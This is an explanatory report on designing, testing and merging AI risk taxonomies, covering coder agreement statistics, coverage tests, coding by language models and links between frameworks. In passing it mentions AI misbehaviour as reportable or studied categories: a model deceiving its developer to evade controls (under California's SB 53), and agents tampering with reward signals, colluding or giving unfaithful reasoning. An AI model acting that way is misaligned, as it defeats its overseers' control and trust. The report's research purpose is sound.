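A tree works best when every case must go to one place and everyone asks the same question first. A complaints office, for instance, has to send each complaint to one team. The AI Act's classes also have a natural order, because a lawyer who finds a system is banned has no reason to ask whether it is high-risk. A short tree is also better for a printed report or a training course, because beyond two or three levels readers have to remember too many earlier answers.

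Independent labels are better than a tree when people with different jobs share one database, when records arrive incomplete, or when the categories are likely to change. But each axis takes time to code. At two minutes per label, coding 1,000 incidents on eight axes takes about 267 hours. An axis isn't worth that time if nobody searches by it or if another label almost always predicts its value.

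An ontology is worth the extra work when people need to trace how a harm came about, or when several companies must exchange risk records that they all interpret the same way. For example, the developer of a hiring model, the firm that builds it into a product and the employer that uses it each know a different part of the chain. An ontology would also suit the Tempe crash, because investigators established how the software, the operator and the company's decisions were connected. A two-paragraph story about a chatbot's bad advice would have too little detail to fill in most of the links.

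A design that combines a tree with independent labels suits a public catalogue with many kinds of reader, as long as the tree's headings don't repeat the labels. Editors can store the labels and use them to build whichever tree a reader needs, such as an actor-first list for a regulator or a harm-first list for a bank. They should choose the default view carefully, because many visitors will never change it.

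## Testing whether a taxonomy works

Editors who store independent labels can rearrange a catalogue for any reader, but each arrangement is only as reliable as its labels. Two people may label the same case differently, or a whole class of harm may have no label. A taxonomy's builder can check for these problems in order of effort, starting with tests that need little more than the list of categories.

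### Form

Nickerson and colleagues build a taxonomy in rounds and give thirteen conditions for stopping, eight of them objective. The builder must have examined every object or a representative sample, and in the last round must not have added, merged or split any axis or category, or merged or split any object. Every category must contain at least one object, and no axis, category within an axis, or combination of categories may appear twice. The other five conditions require judging whether the taxonomy is concise, comprehensive, easy to extend, explanatory, and robust enough to tell objects apart. A taxonomy could meet all eight objective conditions without explaining anything, for example if it sorted risks by whether the date is a prime number.

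Two of the objective conditions fit AI risks poorly. The rule against empty categories would remove "AI welfare" from a taxonomy of incidents, though a builder may want that category in place before the first case occurs. The rule about a representative sample assumes someone knows what the full set of risks looks like. A builder who worked only from news stories could finish a round without changing the taxonomy and still have no category for slow job loss.

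Taxonomy builders also disagree about whether their categories overlap. Slattery and colleagues say their domains are not mutually exclusive and give AI-generated disinformation as a risk that fits two. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of which AI risks large companies publicly acknowledge, describes the same taxonomy's subdomains as designed to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Slattery is an author of both papers. A rule that coders must pick the most relevant subdomain makes each coder choose one per risk, but two coders can still choose different ones.

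A direct test is to take each pair of categories and try to write a case that fits both. An axis with three categories has three pairs, while a list of 24 subdomains has 276 (24 × 23 ÷ 2), which would take about nine hours at two minutes each. Finding overlaps this way takes less work than finding them after coding a thousand incidents.

### Agreement between coders

Suppose two people separately label 100 cases as intentional or unintentional.

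| | Second coder: intentional | Second coder: unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: intentional | 60 | 10 |
| First coder: unintentional | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 cases, but some of this agreement would happen by luck. Each coder calls 70 cases intentional. If they guessed at random in those proportions, both would say "intentional" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and "unintentional" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders filled:

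κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With only 100 cases, the 95% interval for this kappa runs from about 0.34 to 0.71.

Whether an agreement score of 0.52 is good enough depends on the use. Both coders would report that 70% of cases were intentional, so a chart of the totals would look the same with either coder's data. But if a police force wanted a list of the intentional cases, each coder's list would include ten cases missing from the other's.

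Published figures for agreement between raters range from nearly perfect to nearly zero. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of a service that runs AI models into four technical causes, using a rulebook that two raters had refined on a pilot sample. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children, had two people code each one, and measured agreement on 150. For the type of harm and the failure behind it, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. For *Farsight* (2024), people rated 895 possible harms on a four-point scale, with three raters for each harm.

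| What the coders judged | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical cause, four categories | *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | κ = 0.89 |
| Type of harm to children | Jiao and colleagues | α = 0.73 |
| Failure most directly behind the harm | Jiao and colleagues | α = 0.67 |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case | Jiao and colleagues | κ = 0.58 |
| How likely a harm is | *Farsight* | κ = 0.14 |
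| How severe a harm is | *Farsight* | κ = 0.09 |

Krippendorff's usual standard is that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. Their coders had particular trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use. For example, faking a humiliating picture of a classmate "as a joke", as a teenager might, could reasonably be classified as either.

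The wording of the question probably contributed to the low scores for severity. Raters had to say how far they agreed that "this harm is severe", with no definition of severe, so one rater might call a harm severe that another would call moderate. A scale that ties each level to a number of deaths or a sum of money should do better, though raters would still have to guess the numbers.

Careful coders also disagree about whether to classify a harm by its outcome or by the process that led to it. In the case of the 14-year-old who used Character.ai's chatbot, Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as physical because he died, and recorded his emotional reliance as the failure. Another coder might have called the harm psychological. A rule in the codebook can settle such cases if its writer anticipated them.

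There is no comparable figure for entity, intent and timing, the best-known axes. Slattery and colleagues had one team member code each risk, discussing it with the others where necessary, and they say that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders can use the categories reliably. Their paper reports 91% agreement in one early exercise, but that was about which documents to include.

High agreement scores also need careful interpretation. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), two annotators first coded 100 reports of coding agents' failures together. They then coded 30 and 39 reports independently and reached kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 against the lead author's labels. These scores show that the author could teach the categories, but not that strangers, who will be most of a public taxonomy's users, could apply them with only the codebook.

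Kappa can also be misleadingly low when almost every case belongs in one category. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a language model coded Reddit posts about AI harms, and two researchers marked its labels right or wrong. They agreed on 12 of the 14 labels for who was affected, yet their kappa was 0. This happens if one researcher marks all 14 labels right and the other marks 12 right, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 12/14.

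An alternative score, Gwet's AC₁, estimates chance agreement from the average share of labels marked right, here q = 13/14. Chance agreement is then 2q(1 − q) = 0.13, which gives a score of 0.84. Neither score can show whether the researchers would notice a wrong label, because the sample contained hardly any. A better sample would include many cases from every category.

### Leftovers

The share of cases classified as "other" is a quick sign of whether an axis fits. In Slattery and colleagues' database, it ranges from 20% for entity to 30% for intent. Cases can end up in "other" for different reasons, so the builder of an axis should read them before changing it.

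| Reason | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The case fits two categories | Water use, which occurs both before and after deployment | Add "both" |
| The case fits no category | A cosmic ray corrupts a system, so neither a human nor an AI caused the harm | Add a category |
| The source is too vague | A document mentions "privacy issues" without explaining who causes them | Find a better source, or record "unknown" |

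A small "other" share can be just as worrying. An automatic classifier labeled the AI Incident Database, where the share is only about 1% on each of the three axes. News stories describe particular events, which are easier to classify than the general risks in Slattery and colleagues' database, but they rarely reveal intent. The classifier therefore probably gave definite answers in many cases where a careful person would have hesitated.

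When a taxonomy has no "other" option, risks that don't fit can go unnoticed in the nearest category. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) sorted the risks that developers mention when they publish a model. They first used a Google DeepMind taxonomy with no category for a model that works badly, and over 62% of the risks landed under "representation and toxicity". With the MIT taxonomy, which has a category for such failures, the closest equivalent to "representation and toxicity" held 44%, and 37% went under system safety, failures and limitations.

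*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) avoided this problem by sorting 6,639 incidents under 20 security headings plus "out of scope", which was the correct label for incidents involving a biased hiring tool or a surveillance drone.

### Coverage

It is unsurprising when few of the cases used to build a taxonomy fall under "other", since the builder adjusted the categories to fit them. A harder test uses cases gathered independently. The taxonomy of safeguards that *When AI Fails, What Works?* extended did badly on such a test, since 9,629 of the 23,994 labels (40%) needed new subcategories.

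Rowe and colleagues ran a test of this kind on risks. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, leaving out comments because their comment data was incomplete. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about AI harms, extracted short descriptions of the problems and merged duplicates. It then arranged the 20,000 most common descriptions into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing taxonomy.

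Two researchers compared the result with the 24 MIT subdomains. It fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three: power centralisation, environmental harm and AI welfare. It also included harms that the MIT taxonomy does not name, such as unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, the burden of adopting AI at work too early, and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion.

The three missing subdomains are weak evidence against the MIT taxonomy. Rowe and colleagues found some posts on the missing topics, but too few to justify a category. People on Reddit mostly describe their own lives, and ranking their descriptions by frequency drops rare harms, however serious. The additions are more useful evidence. Grief could go under the MIT heading for overreliance, but a company looking there for advice on withdrawing a product might not find any.

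The filter may also have missed more posts about harms than its reported recall of 97% suggests. Recall here is the share of genuine harm posts that the filter kept. The researchers measured it on 50 accepted posts and 50 rejected ones, and the figures imply that one of the rejected posts described a harm. But the filter rejected about 5.2 million posts. If 2% of those described harms, it missed about 100,000, and its true recall would be nearer 80%. Both recall figures are unreliable because they depend on one post in 50. The omissions matter if the missed posts described unusual harms, which a coverage test most needs to include.

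Rao and colleagues compared three independent sources. Of 461,181 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, 64,116 had a section on risks. The researchers sorted the risks from those sections, 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into the seven MIT domains. These are the shares for four of the domains.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
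|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. On malicious use, the gap is large for developers, and fraud and manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. The gap is modest for researchers, at 17% compared with 22%. The developers' figures also reflect copying, since 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates and the comparison counted them all. Incidents are also an imperfect standard, because slow harms to society rarely become news.

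This comparison shows where people direct their attention, but it could not have revealed a missing domain, because every case had to fit one of the seven. For example, an incident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers went under system safety, which obscured the lack of a heading for physical injury. Jiao and colleagues instead started from general taxonomies and revised the list to fit their cases. They found they needed separate types for sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and over-reliance to describe what happened to children.

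### Coding by language models

Few teams can code thousands of cases by hand, so most large studies now use language models. Three have compared how well a model agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. Saeri and colleagues did so on 500 passages from company documents. Mengesha and colleagues did so on two questions about incidents, with three human raters for one and four for the other, and call the comparison a sanity check. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) tested how GPT-4 Turbo coded 200 incidents for what organisations had done to repair the harm and who was involved.

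| Task | People with people | Model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage acknowledge any AI risk? (κ) | 0.43–0.72 | 0.64–0.88 |
| Which risks? (Jaccard) | 0.48–0.64 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Mengesha and colleagues' two questions (κ) | 0.56 and 0.68 | 0.69 and 0.81 |
| What did organisations do to repair the harm? | 93% | 87% |
| Who was involved? | 90% | 79% |

Jaccard similarity is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder picks discrimination and privacy and the other picks discrimination and fraud, the similarity is 1/3.

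A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by making fewer mistakes. Suppose each person classifies 85% of yes-or-no cases correctly, the model classifies 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. Two people then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, while the model and a person agree 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5% of the time. But a model that had learned to make the same mistakes as both people could agree with them just as often, so agreement doesn't show that the labels are right.

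Measured accuracy also depends on how people check the labels. When Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with the MIT repository's existing ones, 83% matched, and many of the mismatches fell where domains overlap. When they reviewed its labels for their own catalogue, they judged fewer than 1% wrong. Reviewers tend to accept a plausible label once they see it, especially if two labels could fit. Rowe and colleagues used the same kind of review to get their figure of 89% precision for assigning posts to categories. In a fair test, people would code the cases before seeing the model's answers.

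People's errors vary from person to person and over time, so some cancel out in a large sample. A model with fixed instructions tends to repeat the same error wherever the same wording occurs. Rao and colleagues classified each risk three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice, which removes random errors but not consistent misunderstandings. The OWASP analysis used three different models and treated their disagreements as a sign that a case was ambiguous. Using different models is better, but models trained on similar text may still make the same mistake.

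If a model's errors are consistent, a builder can correct the totals for them. Suppose a hand-coded sample shows that a model correctly labels 95% of deliberate harms and wrongly labels 10% of the others deliberate. The model then labels 355 of 1,000 incidents deliberate. If the true number is *d*, then 0.95*d* + 0.10(1,000 − *d*) = 355, so *d* = 300. The correction cannot identify which of the 355 labels are wrong.

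A test also needs a large enough sample. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check of the tracker's model on ten incidents, with one from each domain and an extra one from each of the three most common. If a model matched the experts on eight of ten incidents, its true rate of agreement could be between about 44% and 97%. The repository's *incident timeline* reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article with the evidence will follow.

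The correction holds only while the model and the mix of cases stay the same. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses OpenAI's o3-mini to label harm type, severity and affected parties. If a monitor changed models in March and the new one rated more of the same cases severe, its chart would show severe incidents rising that month even if the incidents themselves had not changed. Its editors can avoid this by running both models on the same hand-coded cases and relabelling the old incidents with the new model before publishing the trend.

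## Why taxonomies built on different axes do not merge

Someone with two reliable taxonomies may want to combine them. In the best-documented attempt, Slattery and colleagues wanted a single classification for all the risks they had collected but ended up with two.

The AI Risk Repository found two kinds of existing framework. Some, such as Yampolskiy's table and Critch and Russell's accountability tree, sort risks by how, when or why they arise. Others list particular hazards and harms without exploring their causes. Headings from the first kind, such as "diffusion of responsibility" or "humans create dangerous AI by mistake", did not map to headings from the second, such as "misuse" or "noisy training data", or vice versa. The repository therefore has separate causal and domain taxonomies.

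The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues call "high-level" and "mid-level" sort risks by different criteria, so making either list more detailed wouldn't make one fit inside the other. Towns fit inside countries because both describe location. Noisy training data doesn't fit inside diffusion of responsibility, because data can be noisy whether one company is accountable for it or nobody is. The labels misleadingly suggest that the frameworks differ mainly in how specific they are.

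This division is imperfect. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) objects that some headings in the domain taxonomy, such as "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", can also be causes. Its alternative separates harms from sources of risk more strictly but still has two taxonomies.

### Overlap in both directions

Two taxonomies are easy to merge when every case under a heading in one belongs under a single heading in the other. For example, "voice-cloning fraud" and "fake investment advice" can both go under "fraud". This loses detail but puts no case in the wrong place.

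Risks that share a heading on one axis can fall under different headings on another. Among the eight cases, voice fraud, job loss, poisoned data and water use all come under "human" but belong to three different domains. In Slattery and colleagues' database, 71% of the unfair discrimination risks have the label "AI", so converting "unfair discrimination" into "caused by AI" would be wrong for the other 29%.

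### Different units

Two taxonomies can cover the same subject but classify different things. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their category for discrimination against protected groups with the nearest entries in eight other frameworks. They found ten counterparts but considered none an exact match. One is a control in the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 that calls for organisations to conduct an impact assessment. The control describes an activity rather than a harm, so a company could complete the assessment and still discriminate.

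Incident databases are also hard to merge. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the OECD's monitor groups news stories within a four-day window, so an event that newspapers return to months later can become several entries. The AI Incident Database would add the later stories to the existing record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that MIT's tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and relabels them. Adding the two totals would count the same events twice.

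### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists have names for two mistakes people make when matching categories by label. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they differ because their names do. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* traces the term "jingle" back more than 120 years. The term "jangle" came later, with the example of "intelligence" and "achievement", which may be two names for one phenomenon.

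Some documents use "privacy" to mean state surveillance, so readers who assume it always refers to leaked data commit the jingle fallacy. Taxonomies also divide privacy differently. Rowe and colleagues found four harms in the 74,000 Reddit posts they classed under privacy: leaks of personal information, leaks of business secrets, training on people's data without their consent, and surveillance. Slattery and colleagues put malicious surveillance under malicious actors. A merged total for "privacy" would therefore include surveillance from the first taxonomy but omit much of it from the second.

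*AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives more examples of ambiguous terms. "AI security" may mean protecting AI systems from hackers or the effects of advanced AI on national security. "Alignment" may mean following one user's wishes or respecting the values of a whole society, and the two can conflict.

IBM's atlas calls a chatbot's false answer a "hallucination", while NIST's framework calls it "confabulation". A program that merged the lists by name would keep two entries for one problem, which is the jangle fallacy. Bagehorn and colleagues list the two terms as related, but they also list "overreliance", from a third framework, as related. Overreliance means that users trust a model too much, so merging all three terms would put two different problems under one name and so commit the jingle fallacy.

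In psychology, researchers have paid more attention to jangles (different names for the same thing) than to jingles (one name for different things). *Beyond redundancy* suggests this is because standard statistical tools can detect two measures that give much the same results. Jingles are harder to spot. The same is probably true of AI risks, since readers can see a duplicate in a merged list, but two problems under one heading look like one. A practical test is to read ten cases from each list before combining the headings.

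### Different thresholds

Even categories on the same axis can have different boundaries. Sidhu and colleagues compare what the law counts as a reportable event in several places. California's SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The EU's "serious incident" requires actual harm, but this includes breaches of fundamental rights. Hiring bias could therefore be reportable only in the EU, and a deceptive model that hurt nobody only in California. A combined count of "serious AI events" would match neither definition.

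An early version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at death or serious injury to 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition. A researcher who had only labelled events "above threshold" or "below threshold" under the early version would have to relabel them all, but one who had recorded the number of victims and the cost could apply a different threshold later.

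Severity scales have the same problem. Suppose one database groups incidents by whether they harmed 1–9, 10–99, or 100 or more people, and another uses 1–49 and 50 or more. An incident in the first database's middle band could belong in either of the second's, so placing it requires the original number of victims rather than a conversion table.

### One hundred incidents

Suppose none of these problems arises, and two teams classify the same 100 incidents without error. Team A sorts them by intent and finds 40 intentional and 60 unintentional. Team B sorts them by harm and finds 50 physical and 50 financial. A police force wants to know how many of the intentional incidents were physical attacks so that it can decide whether to hire detectives for violence or for fraud.

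The two published tables can't answer this. Here are two sets of incidents that would produce exactly the same tables:

| | If all intentional harm is physical | If all intentional harm is financial |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional and physical | 40 | 0 |
| Intentional and financial | 0 | 40 |
| Unintentional and physical | 10 | 50 |
| Unintentional and financial | 50 | 10 |
| **Total intentional** | 40 | 40 |
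| **Total physical** | 50 | 50 |

Let *x* be the number of incidents that are both intentional and physical. The other three groups then contain 40 − *x*, 50 − *x* and 10 + *x* incidents. *x* can be any whole number from 0 to 40, and the tables give no reason to prefer one of these 41 values.

Axes of risk are often related, as entity, intent and timing are in Slattery and colleagues' database. Assuming that intent and harm are unrelated gives *x* = 20, but that assumption may be wrong.

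Totals are more informative about overlap when both categories are large. If 90 of the 100 incidents were intentional and 80 were physical, at least 70 would have to be both. But as axes are added, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of totals. Slattery and colleagues' 24 subdomains and three causal axes allow 648 combinations. The overall total and the totals for each category would supply only 30 independent numbers, so 618 more would be needed to determine the count for every combination.

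To find *x*, somebody has to go back to the cases. Recoding the 40 intentional incidents by harm is enough. If 30 are physical, then 10 are financial, and the unintentional incidents must include 20 physical and 40 financial ones. This works only because both teams used the same 100 incidents and kept their records. If Team B had studied a different 100, nobody could infer anything certain about Team A's incidents from its table.

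### AI ethics and AI safety

Two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, have developed largely separate vocabularies for risk. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the two communities using 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because safety has no comparable conference.

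The two researchers made a separate list of risks for each field, refining the detailed categories over three rounds. The ethics list has 60 detailed categories in six groups, and the safety list has 56 in seven. One of the researchers then coded every paper twice from its title and abstract, first with the list for the paper's field and then with both lists combined, choosing up to three categories each time. Both the papers and the categories appeared in random order.

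Some concerns appear almost entirely in one field. The ethics papers cover automated decisions that people can't challenge, data collected without consent, and workers managed by algorithms. The safety papers cover agents that tamper with their own reward signals, collusion between agents, and written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer.

Other categories fit papers from both fields, including lack of interpretability, poor benchmarks, weak governance, changes in data after training, and malicious use. But the two fields tend to ask different questions under the same heading. On interpretability, ethics researchers ask whether someone who was refused a loan gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers ask what is happening inside a model so that they can monitor and control it. On data, ethics researchers want to know where it came from so that someone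 can be held responsible for it, and safety researchers want to know what the model will memorise. A merged category called "lack of transparency" would not separate these questions, so a bank's complaints department and a laboratory's interpretability team would find the same papers under it, though they need different ones.

Ethics and safety papers still overlap, even when they hardly engage with the other field. In such papers, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list. These papers make up 95.4% of the total, according to a language model that scored how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a sample of the scores themselves, but their agreement with the model was modest (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement) until they read the model's explanations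 and revised some of their own judgements.

The risk categories were checked less, since nobody independently coded the same papers. The researchers also built in some of the division by leaving out papers on "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is where the two vocabularies would be most likely to meet. The figures measure what researchers write about, so they can't show whether the harms themselves overlap.

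The design is still good for comparing taxonomies. The researchers coded each paper with its own field's list and then with the combined list, so they could see which categories applied across fields without having to drop any.

### Coding shared cases

The AI Incident Database takes the same approach with events, hosting CSET's harm scheme, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy and the two MIT taxonomies side by side. Its policy is that outside organisations contribute the schemes, if they are good enough, and remain responsible for them. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the database doesn't favour one scheme because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

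When incidents are coded under several schemes, a researcher can answer questions that no single scheme could, such as which harms most often follow from a generalisation failure. But Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the schemes has covered the whole database. Suppose one team codes 300 of 1,600 incidents and another codes 400, each choosing at random. They would have only about 75 in common (300 × 400 ÷ 1,600), too few to compare rare categories. If both teams agreed to start with the same 300, they would have all 300 in common for no extra work.

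Coding the same cases under different schemes also shows which details every scheme leaves out. *The Agent Incident Registry* finds that the OECD's monitor, MIT's tracker and AIAAIC, a hand-curated collection of AI incidents and controversies, have no explicit field for how an AI agent failed. Converting their labels can't supply this information, so someone has to reread the incident reports, which is a good reason to keep them.

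### Recording how categories match

Where nobody can recode the cases, a list of matches between taxonomies is the next best thing, as long as it specifies how good each match is. Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, developed a format for this after finding that most such lists in biology were bare tables with two columns. They recommend a set of standard relationships, which include these five:

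| Match | Meaning | Example from AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two are interchangeable for most searches | Eticas's leakage of personal data and IBM's "revealing personal information in output" |
| Close | The two are interchangeable for some searches | The same leakage and "unauthorised data disclosure" in a web-standards vocabulary |
| Broad | The second category is wider | Discrimination against protected groups and NIST's "harmful bias and homogenization" |
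| Narrow | The second category is narrower | Leakage of personal data and the AI Act's provision on confidentiality attacks |
| Related | There is some unspecified link | Hallucination and overreliance |

Galdon Clavell and colleagues coded the first four examples themselves. They also label the ISO control a "close" match for discrimination, which seems too strong. A list of impact assessments would not satisfy someone searching for cases of discrimination, so "related" would be safer.

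A match between categories may hold in only one direction. A voice fraud can safely go under the wider heading "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", but a case under that heading may not be a voice fraud. Chaining matches can therefore produce absurd results. That heading in the MIT taxonomy also includes plagiarism, so a program could match voice fraud to plagiarism by going up to the heading and down again, even though each step is correct.

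Categories from different axes usually overlap only in part, and none of the five relationships means simply that. An editor can label such a pair "related" and, if someone has counted the cases, add the share they have in common. Matentzoglu and colleagues also want lists to record who made each match, by what method and how confidently, and which matches somebody considered and rejected. Without the rejections, readers can't tell whether a missing pair was rejected or never checked.

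IBM uses this format in its open-source tools, which hold several taxonomies in one linked database. A company that has already classified its products with one taxonomy can keep those labels and look up related risks in another. The original labels should be kept because matches are often wrong at first. If an editor replaced the old labels with "privacy" and later discovered that some had meant surveillance, the editor could not tell which entries to correct. Slattery and colleagues' database keeps quotations and page numbers from the source documents, so a critic can recode any entry.

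### The case for a common vocabulary

Reconciling taxonomies takes time, and regulators in particular may have good reason to accept a cruder shared taxonomy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that regulators can't readily compare audits of different companies, because each auditor organises risks differently. If ten banks each report incidents under their own list of risks, nobody can tell whether AI fraud is rising. Slattery and colleagues also see shared terms as essential for cooperation between governments, such as the joint work on AI by the EU and the United States. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a standard taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness among its proposals.

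A rough common heading can be good enough for following a trend. Suppose that a shared category for fraud misses a fifth of real cases, and that cases rise from 200 to 400 in a year. The regulator counts 160 and then 320, which is too low both times, but still sees that fraud has doubled and can act. The measured trend would be wrong only if the share of missed cases changed, for example because a large bank started using the heading differently.

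Linking categories across frameworks can also reduce repeated testing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link their category for leaked personal data to seven outside frameworks, so that evidence from one test can count towards all seven. Only four of the links are exact matches, so an auditor would have to check what the other three leave out, but this should still take less work than running seven tests.

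Sidhu and colleagues make a useful distinction between definitions and taxonomies. Conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because they determine who must report what, and governments eventually have to reconcile them, as New York did by adopting California's. Taxonomies that address different questions can coexist. On that view, regulators should agree on what triggers a report, what counts as one incident, and a short list of headings on each axis they need. A company could then put its own label beside the shared one. This would add a box to the form, but it would let the regulator re-sort old reports when the shared headings changed.
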